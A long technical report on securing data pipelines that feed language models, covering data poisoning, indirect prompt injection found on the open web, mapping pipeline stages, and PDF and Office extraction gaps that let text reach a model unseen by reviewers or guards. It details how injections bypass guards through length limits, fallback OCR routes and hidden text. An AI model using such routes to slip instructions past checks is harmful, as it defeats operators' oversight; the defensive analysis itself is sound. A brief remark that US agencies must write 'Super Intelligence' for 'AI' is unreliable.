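# End-to-end security assurance for data pipelines that feed language models

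## Untrusted content and the path to a language model

A large language model takes in text during training, when its developer adjusts it on a large corpus, and during use, when someone gives it a task and material to read. Much of this text comes from people the developer has never met, such as bloggers, forum commenters, job applicants and customers. Before the text reaches the model, a series of programs fetches, converts and sorts it, and discards parts of it. This series is called a pipeline, and each program in it that drops, changes, ranks, splits or passes on content is a stage.

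Security matters in a pipeline because the operator does not write most of the content that passes through it. Untrusted content is any input that someone outside the operator's control can write or alter. A trust boundary is the point where such content enters a component that the operator relies on. A company's private document store can be on the untrusted side of that boundary if outsiders can send in files that end up there.

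Engineers built most pipeline stages to improve text, save money or find relevant passages, but these stages also affect security. A spam filter may happen to discard a hostile page, while a program that simplifies pages may remove the formatting that showed a passage to be suspicious. Because these effects are unintended, an operator who wants to rely on them has to measure them.

### The training path and the document path

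The training path starts with a crawler, a program that visits web addresses and saves what the servers return. Many studies use Common Crawl, a public archive of such pages. Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026), a post by the company's security staff, puts each monthly snapshot at two to three billion pages. The crawler aims for broad coverage, but it skips pages behind a login and sites that ask crawlers to stay away, usually through a small file named robots.txt. According to Engadget's *Google joins OpenAI and Anthropic in promising new scraping controls*, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have committed to honour a new signal in that file that lets a publisher refuse AI training in general without naming each company's crawler. The signal does not stop a site owner who wants hostile text in a training corpus, because that owner will leave it out.

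Next, the extractor turns the saved page into plain text, removing menus, scripts and layout code, which take up storage and computing time and teach a model little about language. During curation, filters drop pages that are too short, in the wrong language or of poor quality, and deduplication removes repeated text so that the developer does not pay to train on it many times. A tokenizer then cuts the remaining text into tokens, the short strings of characters that a model processes, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to predict them.

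The document path belongs to retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers a query using documents fetched from a collection. Someone uploads a file, such as a supplier's contract, and an extractor produces its text. A splitter cuts the text into chunks, because whole documents take up too much of the model's limited input and short passages are easier to match to a question. An embedding model converts each chunk into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to passages with similar meanings. An index stores the result before anyone asks a question.

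When a question arrives, the retriever compares it with the index and picks out the closest chunks. The reranker, a slower and more accurate program, scores each of those against the question and keeps the best few. A guard, a classifier that scores content as safe or hostile, then checks them. It is the only stage on the document path whose main purpose is security. The system combines the chunks that pass with the question to form the model's context, the full text that the model reads before it answers.

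In *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues (2026) explain that operators use retrieval because it bases answers on actual documents and lets them update the system's knowledge by refreshing the index, without retraining the model. They also identify context assembly as a weak point that researchers have neglected. Because the context has limited room, the order of the chunks and the point where the system cuts them off determine which evidence the model sees.

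### Three kinds of unwanted input

Data poisoning means placing content in training data to change how the trained model behaves. A poisoner might publish pages that associate a brand with praise, or a rare phrase with unusual behaviour. The content reaches the model only if it is among the tokens used in the training run, so a page that the crawler saved but the deduplication stage deleted does not reach it. To succeed, the content must also shift the model's behaviour after training on everything else, and the number of documents this takes has to be determined empirically.

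In indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts malicious instructions into the data or tools that a model uses while it completes someone else's query (Gavish, 2026, *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*). The weakness lies in how developers build applications that use models. Many of these applications combine the developer's instructions and third-party data in one stretch of natural language, with no reliable way to keep the two apart (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*). An injection reaches the model when the instruction is in its context during a task and is complete enough to read as an instruction. A test should separately record whether the model then obeys.

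Some harmful material gets into the pipeline without an attacker, such as abuse copied from a forum, a stranger's home address, incorrect medical advice, or a three-year-old price list. The model may repeat this material after training on it (the training path), or the material can shape an answer when a chunk containing it enters the context (the document path). Measurement is somewhat easier here than for planted content. Nobody is altering the material to get past a filter, so the rate in last month's traffic is a fair guide to next month's, as long as the sources stay the same. The rate of planted content is harder to predict because it depends on what an attacker decides to do next.

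One page can fall under more than one of these headings. An instruction in a web page is an indirect prompt injection when an AI agent (a model that browses or acts on someone's behalf) opens the page. The same instruction becomes training text if a crawler saves the page and curation does not remove it.

An input survives if it passes every stage and reaches the model with its harmful effect intact. The definition includes the harmful effect because stages can change content as well as drop it. If the splitter cuts an instruction in two and the retriever picks only the second half, some of the attacker's words reach the model, but the attack may still fail.

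### Test results and assurance

Suppose an operator feeds 500 hostile documents to a guard, and the guard stops 490 of them. This test result describes only how that version of the guard handled those documents. Assurance is a justified claim about what will happen, for instance that fewer than one in a hundred hostile uploads will reach the model over the coming year.

The 500 trials support a broader security claim only under three assumptions, which the trials cannot establish. Future attackers must write documents much like the 500, the guard must see the same text as the model, and nobody must change the extractor or the chunk size without checking the result again. Adaptive attackers, who alter the input in response to the defences, are a reason to doubt the first assumption. The second can fail when files contain hidden text. An assurance case is a written document that links the security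 claim to its evidence and to the known reasons for doubt. Gavish does not regard indirect prompt injection as a problem that engineers solve once. If he is right, a claim about it should include a date and the configuration it covers.

An operator needs to know which inputs survive the full path. The result for the 490 documents doesn't show whether the retriever would ever have picked the ten that got through, or whether the model would have done anything with them.

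### Hostile text on the open web

People already put instructions for AI systems on public web pages. Google's staff looked for them in Common Crawl. They first searched for well-known injection phrases, then used Google's Gemini model to assess the intent of each suspicious passage and whether it fitted the page around it, and finally reviewed the results by hand. They needed the later steps because most of the raw matches were harmless research papers, teaching material and security articles about prompt injection. Sewani had the same problem in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, a post from the security company Forcepoint. An attack and a lesson about it can use identical wording, so an analyst has to check whether the page hides the phrase and whether the phrase is addressed to a machine or quoted as an example.

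Google repeated the scan on several snapshots and found that detections in the category it calls malicious rose by 32% from November 2025 to February 2026. That category covers attempts to steal data or destroy files. It excludes the pranks, search-engine promotion and notices telling AI agents to go away that Google also found. The post gives no count for either month, so the rise could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. Google does describe the data-theft attempts as small in number, which suggests a low base, and low counts can vary by a large percentage through chance. Google also doesn't say whether the figure accounts for differences in snapshot size. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how fast such text is spreading, though the scans are decent evidence that it exists.

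Khodayari and colleagues provide the missing kind of figure, but for an earlier date. They searched about half of the October 2025 Common Crawl, or 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections and found 27,860 matches. After grouping similar cases and inspecting them, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about eight pages in a million. They confirmed fewer than half of the matches, even though they accepted every match in an HTTP header (the technical lines that a server sends ahead of a page) without individual review, reasoning that such phrases have no ordinary use there. At least 5,408 of the confirmed injections were in headers.

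The count of header injections depends heavily on how an injection is defined. *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026), a post from the security vendor Signals Corps, covers 217 million Common Crawl responses. It reports 7,959 sites with headers aimed at AI agents, but only 30 injection attempts among them. That is roughly a thirtieth of the injection rate per million responses that Khodayari and colleagues' header count implies. The two scans used different data and may have counted different units, but a gap this large suggests that they also used different criteria to separate notices from attacks. On the training path, an extractor that keeps only the body of a page drops the headers, so the thousands of header injections that Khodayari and colleagues count would go no further than the crawler.

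Most of the text is also less sinister than the word "injection" suggests. Site operators placed about 81% of the Common Crawl cases. Most of the rest were in content such as job postings, and under 2% were in user comments. Khodayari and colleagues then added cases from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, for a total of 15,387. The largest group in this expanded set, 8,894 cases, was meant to disrupt the reader, typically by demanding random or endless output. Protecting personal or copyrighted material was an aim in 4,093 cases, exposing bots in 3,096, and extracting secrets in only 13. These groups overlap because the researchers could assign several aims to one injection.

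Rare cases can still be serious. Sewani's ten examples include a page with complete instructions for a $5,000 payment, aimed at agents that hold payment credentials. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, although Forcepoint took the reuse of templates across sites as a sign of organised tooling.

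Injections tend to stay up. About two thirds of the affected pages that the Internet Archive had saved a year earlier already contained an injection then. An operator who misses the text in one snapshot may therefore well collect it in the next.

These scans miss a good deal, as the researchers acknowledge. Common Crawl leaves out most social media. A phrase search misses unusual wording, most other languages and text inside images. A site can also show hostile text only to AI agents and serve ordinary crawlers a clean page. Censys and Shodan, which find machines by network address rather than by following links, turned up injections on 1,757 more hosts, about six times as many as Common Crawl did. For these reasons, Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound. Their finding that 99% of injections are attempts to override the model's task also needs some caution, because override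 phrases were a large part of what they searched for.

The scans cover only public pages, so they cannot show how often someone uploads a hostile contract or CV to a private collection. They also look for instructions, which a poisoned training page may not contain. A false statement repeated across many sites, for example, would match no phrase on the list, so the open-web counts provide almost no information about data poisoning.

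Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections they had found affect models. They asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 distinct injections, gave each model every page in four representations, and read all 5,200 outputs. The models followed the injected instruction in 3.9% of runs on plain text, 1.1% on HTML and 0.2% on the raw server response. Small models followed it in 8% of plain-text runs. The researchers attribute the higher rate on plain text to the lack of markup showing that a passage is hidden, which makes the instruction look like ordinary content.

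The low rates on the longer formats are partly an artefact. About a quarter of the raw-response runs ended in an error because the page was too long for the model, so the model could not follow the instruction in those runs. The plain-text rate has a different problem, because stripping a page down to text would normally remove an instruction that appeared only in a header or a comment, and the model would never receive it. The experiment also placed the page directly in the model's context, without a retriever or guard, and the researchers present it as a measure of susceptibility in one summarisation task.

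## How to map every stage between source and model

To find out how a working system would have handled Khodayari and colleagues' test pages, an operator would need to know every program between the page and the model. Security engineers usually begin by drawing a data-flow diagram, which shows how information moves through a system.

The diagram has five elements. A source is a person or outside system that provides content, such as a supplier who sends an email. A process is a program that acts on content, so every pipeline stage is a process. A store, such as a search index or a folder of crawled pages, holds content between processes. A flow is the movement of content from one of these to another, shown as an arrow. Trust boundaries appear as lines across the flows.

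Threat modelling means working out in advance how someone could misuse a system. A team asks what could go wrong at each element of the diagram. Many teams use STRIDE, a checklist from Microsoft that covers spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. They give most attention to flows that cross a trust boundary, because outsiders can act there without breaking in first.

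nccdavid (2024), in *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models*, an analysis published by the security company NCC Group, gives an example. A server holds protected records behind an internal interface. Users reach that interface through a front end that limits their requests, while the language model can call it directly. On the diagram, two arrows lead to the same records and only one passes the access check. A user whose text can steer the model may therefore get records that the front end would refuse. nccdavid concludes that designers should treat the model itself as a possible attacker, which puts a trust boundary after the model as well as before it. The analysis contains no failure rates, but the conclusion depends on the wiring and applies to any model that outsiders' text can influence.

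Where the boundaries fall also depends on where each part runs. Palanisamy and colleagues classify RAG systems by where the data sits, where retrieval and generation take place, and how the parts share updates. If a phone searches private files locally and sends the best passages to a cloud model, content crosses a boundary between the retriever and the model. That boundary doesn't exist when the whole system runs in one company's cloud.

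A data repository on the training path is easy to draw wrongly. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that a repository is often a list of links to other people's servers (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). An attacker who buys one of the listed domains can change what later users download. The diagram should therefore show those servers as outside sources, with content crossing the boundary at each download.

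Vassilev and colleagues note that different organisations often handle data collection, training and application development, and that few developers of large general-purpose models publish key details of their data sources. A company that buys access to a model can map its own document path, but most of the training path will appear as a single box labelled with the supplier's name. The company should keep that box on the map and mark it as unknown.

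### The record for each stage

A diagram may show an arrow from the extractor to the guard without showing whether the guard gets the whole text. Each stage therefore needs a written record with six entries:

- Input and output representation, meaning the form that content has at that point, such as file bytes, a rendered page, extracted text or tokens. Two extractors can produce different text from the same file, so the record should name the program and its version.
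- What the stage drops, changes or reorders. A PDF extractor may discard comments and read straight across two columns.
- What the stage inspects. A program can receive a whole file and check only its type.
- What never arrives, and why.
- Who can change the configuration, including suppliers who update a hosted service and staff who can edit a block list.
- What happens on an error or timeout. A stage fails closed if it stops the content, and fails open if it lets the content through unchecked.

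Outsiders can sometimes cause the error, for instance by sending a file that takes a long time to process. If a guard fails open, its measured detection rate applies only to documents it finishes checking.

Penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their own systems, need much of the same information. nccdavid recommends giving them documentation of the systems on either side of the model, the expected data formats, the environment settings and the model's initial prompt. Tests of AI systems are slow and produce a lot of output to read, so this documentation lets testers test more for the same money.

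### Four reasons why content never arrives

If a hostile passage is missing from a guard's log, there are four possible explanations, and each calls for a different response.

An earlier stage may remove a passage before a later stage can assess it. Curation filters, for example, cannot assess advertisements that an extractor has already stripped from a page. This removal can protect the model, but only while the earlier stage keeps working the same way. If engineers replace the extractor to get better text, they may remove a protection that nobody had written down.

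A stage may have truncated the passage to fit a length limit. nccdavid cites the text encoder of the image generator Stable Diffusion, which accepts about 70 tokens, and notes that systems often ignore anything past such a limit. Long hostile input can then push later text past the limit, including the developer's closing instructions. The record should state the limit, its unit and which end the program cuts. It should also state whether later stages have the same limit, because a guard with a lower limit than the model leaves part of the text unchecked.

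The passage may also have reached the model by another route. A document's title can reach the model as metadata while the guard checks only the body. A cache can supply text that an older version of the guard approved, and a fallback parser can take over when the main one fails. In AI agents, the result of a web search or database query goes directly into the model's context for the next step, and a guard that checks only retrieved documents never receives it. The operator has to send the content through the guard or put a second check on the other route, because improving the guard's accuracy does not help with content that bypasses it.

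Finally, the stage may receive only a sample. If reviewers read a random 2% of an assistant's answers, they have a 2% chance of reading any particular harmful answer. If 50 answers are harmful, they have about a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of reading at least one. Sampling can reveal a recurring problem but will usually miss a single attack.

### An email with a PDF attachment

Suppose a supplier emails a 40-page contract as a PDF containing 20,000 tokens of text, and an employee later asks the company's assistant what notice period the contract specifies. The system and its figures are invented, but each stage is typical. The OCR (optical character recognition) service in the fourth row reads text from page images.

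| Stage (who can change its settings) | Input → output | Drops, changes or reorders | Inspects | Never receives, and why | On error or timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail gateway (IT team) | Raw email → raw email | Removes banned file types; rewrites links | Sender; known malware | Internal email: another route | Holds the email |
| Email parser (IT team) | Raw email → body text and PDF file | Drops the formatted body if a plain one exists | Nothing | Banned files: gateway removed them | Logs a failure |
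| PDF extractor (search team) | PDF file → plain text | Drops comments and images; may reorder columns | Nothing | Email body: goes straight to the guard | After 30 seconds, sends the file to the OCR service |
| OCR service, missing from the first drawing (outside supplier) | PDF file → page images → plain text | Misreads some characters | Nothing | PDFs that the extractor finishes in time: another route | Logs a failure |
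| Guard (security team) | Plain text → same text, if it passes | Drops documents it scores as hostile | First 3,000 tokens | Later tokens: length limit. OCR text: another route | Blocks the document |
| Splitter (search team) | Plain text → 400-token chunks | Separates some clauses from their headings | Nothing | Blocked documents: guard removed them | Retries, then logs a failure |
| Embedding model and index (search team) | Chunks → lists of numbers, stored with the chunks | Skips exact duplicates | Nothing | Blocked documents: guard removed them | Retries overnight |
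| Retriever (search team) | Question and index → 20 chunks | Drops the rest; sorts by similarity | Similarity to the question | Duplicates: index stage removed them | Returns no chunks |
| Reranker (search team) | 20 chunks → 5 chunks | Drops 15; reorders the rest | Relevance to the question | Other chunks: retriever removed them | Passes on the retriever's top five |
| Context assembly (application team) | Question and 5 chunks → context | Leaves out chunks beyond 1,800 tokens | Total length | Other chunks: reranker removed them | Shows the user an error |
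| Assistant model (model supplier) | Context → answer | Condenses and rewords | Whole context | Fifth chunk: length limit | Shows the user an error |
| Answer review (compliance team) | Answer → reviewer's note | Nothing | A random 2% of answers | Other answers: sample | Has no effect on answers already sent |

The first drawing had a single line from the extractor through the guard to the splitter. A developer then added the OCR service because some scanned contracts took too long, and connected its output directly to the splitter. Any PDF that takes more than 30 seconds to extract now enters the index without passing through the guard, so the guard's fail-closed behavior doesn't apply to it.

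A hostile instruction on page 31 would get past the guard even on the normal route. The guard reads only the first 3,000 of the 20,000 tokens, about six pages. The splitter then divides the whole text into about 50 chunks, and the retriever may select any of them. Raising the guard's limit would close this gap and rerouting the OCR text would close the one on the OCR route, but neither change would close both.

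To reach the model, page 31's chunk must still be among the 20 the retriever returns and then among the reranker's first four, because four chunks take up 1,600 of the 1,800 available tokens and a fifth would not fit. These stages select for relevance, so whether the page reaches the model depends on the employee's question. The security team controls only one row of the table, but other teams can affect what its guard receives and what the model reads by changing the chunk size or the time limit.

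### Checking the map against the running system

People draw a map from memory, documents and code, any of which may be wrong. The operator can compare the map with the running system in four ways.

A tracer is a harmless, uniquely marked input sent through the pipeline to see where it goes. In the email example, a tester could place a different made-up word in the message body, in a PDF comment, on page 1 and on page 31. Searching every store and log for those words shows which parts of the email reach each stage. The retriever selects text by meaning, so each made-up word should sit in an ordinary sentence that a test question can match.

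Tracers reveal only the routes they take. A small, clean test PDF would never trigger the 30-second timeout, so the tester has to cause errors deliberately to find the routes that data takes after them. A filter may drop a made-up word as noise but keep normal text, and a guard may pass a harmless tracer but block an attack. If a tracer arrives, it therefore proves that a route exists but doesn't show how often hostile content would get through.

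Vassilev and colleagues describe a related method for the training path, in which researchers inserted canaries, artificial examples that are easy to recognise, into training data and measured how well the model had memorised them. If the model repeats a canary, the canary must have reached training. If the model doesn't repeat it, that is only weak evidence that the canary didn't reach training, because a model can train on a passage without memorising it. A developer with access to the final training files gets a clearer answer by searching them for the canary.

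Counts can reveal routes that nobody thought to test. For each stage, the number of inputs should equal the number of outputs plus the inputs that were dropped, failed or are still waiting. Suppose the email parser sends 1,000 PDFs to the extractor in a day. The extractor records 940 texts and 12 failures, which leaves 48 files unexplained. The guard blocks 9 of the 940 texts and passes 931, but the index gains text from 979 PDFs. That is 48 more than the guard passed, the same number that went missing at the extractor, which suggests that a route bypasses the guard.

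This check requires document identifiers that stay with the content, because the splitter turns one document into many chunks. It also misses changes inside a document. If an extractor returns an empty page, or only the first half of a contract, the document still counts as a success. Errors can also cancel out, for example when one stage loses ten documents and another indexes ten twice.

To see how documents change between stages, the operator saves the exact output of each stage for some inputs. An engineer can then compare the PDF with the extracted text, the chunks and the final context. Each copy must come from the point where the next stage reads its input, because a logging program may shorten or reformat the text. Copies take up space and may contain personal data that the operator has a duty to delete. Copies from only a sample of inputs may also miss a rare route through the pipeline.

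The fourth method relies on provenance, the record of where content came from and who has changed it. A provenance label might give a chunk's source file, its sender and the version of the extractor. Lineage is the record of which inputs and processing steps produced each item. If the labels stay with the data, an engineer can trace a passage in the model's context back to the email it came from. A passage without a label, or with a gap in its lineage, points to a stage missing from the map.

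Labels fail when a stage discards them or combines content from several sources. A summary of two emails should have the label of the less trusted one, but a program may wrongly give it the label of the employee who requested it. A correct label doesn't make the content safe, since a known supplier can send a malicious file. Once the content is in the context, the model may ignore the label, because instructions and data share one channel.

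The code around the model can still act on where text came from. nccdavid describes a design that uses two models to summarise product reviews. The model with access to the user's account never reads the reviews and puts a placeholder in its answer. A second model, without that access, summarises the reviews, and ordinary code then replaces the placeholder with the summary. The application can do this only if it has a record of which text came from strangers.

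### What official guidance asks for

Government guidance asks for provenance and some record of data flow. The most detailed advice on provenance is in *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends that organisations track where their data comes from and log its path through an AI system. They should keep these records in a signed, append-only ledger, sign each dataset when it arrives, and add a new entry describing each lasting change. Before training, the developer should check the database's certificate and abort the run if the check fails.

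These measures are good at detecting tampering but less useful for finding out what a stage does in normal operation. A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, will reveal that someone altered a PDF in storage. But extracted text always has a different hash from the PDF, whether the extractor dropped one page number or ten pages. The rule about new entries also doesn't cover temporary changes, such as shortened text that a guard reads and then discards.

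NSA concedes that web crawls have no original curated version to compare hashes with. It also considers it impractical at present to prescribe exact methods for filtering out bad training data. Ideally, it says, dataset curators and model providers would attest to their filtering methods and supply evidence such as test results. This comes close to asking for a stage record, but NSA does not specify what the evidence should contain. It organises its advice by six phases in the life of an AI system, from planning to monitoring. Crawling, extraction and filtering would all fall within one phase, "Collect & Process Data".

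Vassilev and colleagues likewise recommend provenance information for the AI supply chain and hash checks on web downloads. Their RAG diagram shows no extractor, splitter or guard between a resource, such as a vector database, and the model's context. However, they report that some injections can persist through chunking and filtering, which is a good reason to record those stages. Their publication is a taxonomy meant to inform later practice guides, so they did not need to supply a mapping method.

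NIST has begun work on more practical documents. NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025) is a preliminary draft that adds AI considerations to a list of 106 cybersecurity outcomes. According to Farmer and Abutouq, who summarised it for the law firm Wilson Elser, NIST urges organisations to maintain maps of end-to-end AI data flows so that they can enforce boundaries and detect anomalies. This is the closest that the official documents come to asking for a pipeline map. In a discussion essay on the draft, NIST (2026) reports that commenters wanted more concrete references, and wanted developers to capture, sign and monitor the lineage of training data as rigorously as they do for code. The project page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, gives the status as "Reviewing Comments", so the wording may still change. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which US agencies must now write in place of "AI".)

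NIST is also preparing control overlays, which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of system. Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025), in *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI*, acknowledged that existing guidelines are often very high-level, and listed data provenance among the needs. An overlay for language-model assistants could fill the gap on the document path. As of 20 October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* listed that overlay as planned. It offered only a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts rather than generating text, so operators have to design their own stage records for now.

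### Keeping the map current

A common objection to mapping is that the map soon goes out of date. Developers change chunk sizes or add fallback parsers, and suppliers update hosted services. The NSA gives the simpler example of an upstream system switching a value from miles to kilometres. A wrong map can be worse than none if people use it to justify skipping a check.

A map that somebody updates by hand once a year can easily go out of date. Operators can avoid much of this problem by generating the map from lineage records. Each time a stage runs, it records its name, version and settings, and the identifiers of its inputs and outputs. A program then draws the arrows by matching the outputs of one stage to the inputs of the next. At each change, it compares the new map with the last approved one. A new arrow or a changed setting holds up the release until someone has updated the stage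 record and decided which tests to repeat.

A generated map shows only stages that write lineage records, so it would leave out the OCR service if the developer never set that up. It also leaves out routes that haven't run, such as an error route that nothing triggered last month but an attacker might trigger tomorrow. The operator should therefore draw a second map from the code and configuration, and compare the two. A tracer can test any route that appears only on the second map, since nobody has seen it in use. If a route appears only on the generated map, the code and configuration don't explain it. The operator still depends on reconciling the counts to find stages missing from both maps.

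Lineage records can supply versions and settings, but some entries will always need a person to decide, for example, whether a dropped comment matters for security. Suppliers may change a hosted model or OCR service without notice. The operator can ask for version numbers in the contract and send the same tracers through every week. The tracers would reveal some of those changes, but only in the kinds of content they contain.

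## When a check and the model read different versions of the same content

An employee who opens the supplier's contract in a PDF viewer sees a page, while the company's assistant gets text extracted from the same file, and the two can differ. A representation mismatch occurs when a person or a check approves one form of the content and the model receives another form with a different meaning. Extracted text always differs from the page, since it has no fonts or margins, but most differences don't affect the meaning.

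Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, set two conditions for faithful extraction from a PDF, which compare the claims a person can see on the page with those in the extracted text. Extraction is sound if the text contains no material claim that is absent from the page or contradicts it. It is complete if the text includes every visible claim that the task depends on. A claim is material if it would change the answer to a question or the facts in a summary. Whether an extraction is good enough therefore depends on the task. For example, a missing page number matters to someone who needs a citation but not to someone asking about the notice period.

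Hidden injection breaks soundness, because the model reads a claim or an instruction that the reviewer never saw. If a visible limit, exception or warning never reaches the model, that silent omission breaks completeness. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026), a study of Office files, gives the example of a pump manual whose footer states a maximum safe pressure of 80 psi. If the extractor drops the footer, the model's summary can be correct in every sentence and still leave out the limit. A guard that looks for hostile text won't detect the omission, because nobody has added a false statement. Silent omission doesn't require an attacker either, since ordinary manuals also have limits in their footers.

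An altered value breaks both conditions. Li describes an Excel budget spreadsheet in which a cell stores 1,000,000 but is formatted to display amounts in thousands, so the person sees $1,000. Most extractors return the stored number, so the model receives a total that contradicts the page and doesn't receive the total that the page shows.

A guard can also fail without a mismatch, when it receives the same text as the model but scores a hostile instruction as safe. Better training may correct this ordinary classifier error, but it can't correct a mismatch, because the guard's input doesn't contain the words it would have to judge. To tell the two apart, an operator can save the text that the model received and run the guard on it. The original failure was a mismatch if the guard blocks this text, but if the guard passes it, the error would have happened even without a mismatch.

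### How a PDF's text can differ from its page

A PDF holds instructions for drawing a page. For each piece of text, the file gives a series of numeric codes, a font and a position. A PDF viewer and a text extractor look up the same codes in different places.

A PDF viewer draws a letter by looking up its code in the font, which contains the shape. A text extractor looks up the code in a font-to-Unicode table, which gives the character. The PDF format includes this table so that people can search and copy text in unusual fonts. The standard doesn't require the shape and the character to match, so a page can show one word while its extracted text contains another. If the table is missing, the extractor uses the shapes' names or the raw codes instead, and different extractors can get different text from the same file.

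An author can also attach replacement text to a passage. Accessibility tools and copy functions use this text instead of the words on the page. Some extractors return the replacement text and others ignore it.

Layers can also make the extracted text differ from the displayed page. A building plan, for example, might have a wiring layer that readers can switch on or off. A viewer doesn't draw the layer when it is off, but an extractor that ignores the setting still returns its text. Similarly, text beyond the edge of the page or behind a picture can reach the model even though a reader can't see it.

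Extracted text can be in a different order from the text on the page, even when all of it is visible. Because each piece of text has its own position, the file can list the pieces in any order without changing how the page looks. An extractor that follows the file's order may return the whole left column of a table before the right one, which separates each label from its value. The model then receives all the visible words and no hidden ones, so a filter for hidden text would not detect the problem.

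These features support accessibility, searching and copying, so Liu and Ming do not regard them as defects in the format. PDF's designers had no reason to require the page and the text to match, because language models did not yet read the text on people's behalf.

### Why Office extractors drop text that people can see

A Word document is a ZIP archive of linked files. One file holds the body text, and others hold the headers, footers and footnotes. Word follows the links and puts all of this text on the page, but an extractor that opens only the body file misses the rest. An extractor that reads only ordinary paragraphs can also miss text boxes, because the document stores them as drawing objects.

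To see how common such losses are, Li tested ten widely used extractors on Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. He analysed the source code of the underlying libraries to find places that can hold text, then put a tracer in each and searched every extractor's output for it. In 31 places, at least one extractor's output differed from what the Office program shows by default. In 19 of these, extractors returned text that the default view hides, and in the other 12 they dropped text that it shows.

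The extractors' results for Word files suggest that reducing one kind of error can increase the other. The python-docx library dropped text from six visible places and returned text from one hidden place. Apache Tika, which reads more of the archive, dropped text from one visible place but returned text from three hidden ones. An operator who switches from python-docx to Tika to recover missing footers may also extract more text that reviewers don't see.

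"Hidden" here means only that the default view leaves the text out. Speaker notes in a presentation count as hidden because a slide show doesn't display them, although a reviewer can open them with a click. Li found notes in 71% of 312 presentations from public collections, so extractors often return hidden text even when no attacker is involved.

In the same collections, 56% of 1,000 Word documents had text in a footer, 13% had footnotes and 12% had text boxes. An extractor could miss this text, but Li did not measure how often that would have changed an answer, and many footers probably contain little more than a title. The files came from a government corpus and national open-data portals, so the rates may be different in a company's contracts.

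### Earlier cases of programs that disagree

Security researchers call the general problem a parser differential, meaning that two programs interpret the same input differently. *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) formally describes attacks that exploit such differences. In a typical case, a program removes dangerous code from a web page, but the browser interprets the cleaned page differently and may still find code to run.

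Testing can reveal differences between two parsers but usually can't rule them out. For many complex formats, no general procedure can decide whether two parsers accept exactly the same inputs. The standard for Office files is more than 5,000 pages long, so programs that implement it can differ in many places.

Digital signatures provide an older example of two people seeing different versions of the same document. In *Shadow Attacks*, Mainka, Mladenov and Rohlmann (2021) changed signed PDFs without triggering any warning in the viewer. The signature still appeared valid, but the reader saw a different page from the one the signer had approved.

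In *PDF Mirage*, Markwood, Shen and colleagues (2017) came closest to the present problem. They made PDFs whose visible pages differed from the text that online services extracted, and tested them on three kinds of service. In a copy of the system that the INFOCOM conference used to assign papers to reviewers, an author could influence who reviewed a paper. Turnitin, a plagiarism detection service, gave plagiarised papers low, natural-looking similarity scores. Bing, Yahoo! and DuckDuckGo listed the test files under words that readers would not see on the page, though the attack failed on Google. None of these services used a language model to answer questions, but all relied on extracted text to avoid the extra work of reading page images.

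### Tests of PDF tools and chat services

To look for disagreements systematically, Liu and Ming started with a machine-readable version of the PDF standard and had a language model suggest where programs might reasonably differ. From these suggestions they generated 532 groups of test files, ran them through several PDF programs and narrowed the results down to 25 "extraction gaps". In each gap, the displayed page and the extracted text are both stable but differ from each other. Eleven gaps hide text from the reader. Of the other 14, three replace text, three change its order, and eight depend on missing or incomplete font information.

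All 16 PDF tools tested had at least nine of the gaps. Adobe Acrobat had the fewest, although it exported no text from several test files, which doesn't count as reading them correctly. PDFium, an open-source library, had the most, with 22.

To test whether the differences affected answers, Liu and Ming used the gaps to build one-page documents in which a false claim or wrong answer appeared only in the extracted text. They sent these to seven commercial model services and asked for a summary or for a fact from the document. They counted a gap as exposed if at least one of ten attempts succeeded. The services exposed between 12 and 21 gaps.

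The lenient standard of one success in ten made little difference, because the attack worked at least eight times out of ten in 161 of the 169 successful combinations of gap, service and task. The researchers also ran 1,260 trials with the same documents after removing the gaps, and the false claim never appeared. This is strong evidence that the gaps caused the wrong answers.

The counts don't show how likely an attack is. The researchers chose the 25 gaps, and an attacker needs only one that works, so a service with 12 gaps is not necessarily much safer than one with 21.

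Whether an attack on Google's Gemini 3 worked depended partly on how the file was submitted. When Liu and Ming sent one-page files through its API, the interface that other programs use to call the model, 12 of the 25 attacks succeeded, but none did when they uploaded the files to Gemini's web chat. The web chat apparently converted each page to an image and read that, so claims that existed only in the extracted text never reached the model.

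The researchers then put the attack page at the end of longer, otherwise harmless files. All 25 attacks still failed at 40 and 80 pages, but 21 succeeded at 120 pages. The service had probably switched from page images to text extraction somewhere between 80 and 120 pages. Liu and Ming suspect that it did so to save money, because reading images costs more with every page, but they could not see inside the service. Users received no notice of the change. Someone who had tested the web chat only with short files would have seen every attack fail and wrongly assumed the same for contracts long enough to be processed by text extraction. The web chat also had more gaps with the 120-page files than the API did, which suggests that it used a different extractor for them.

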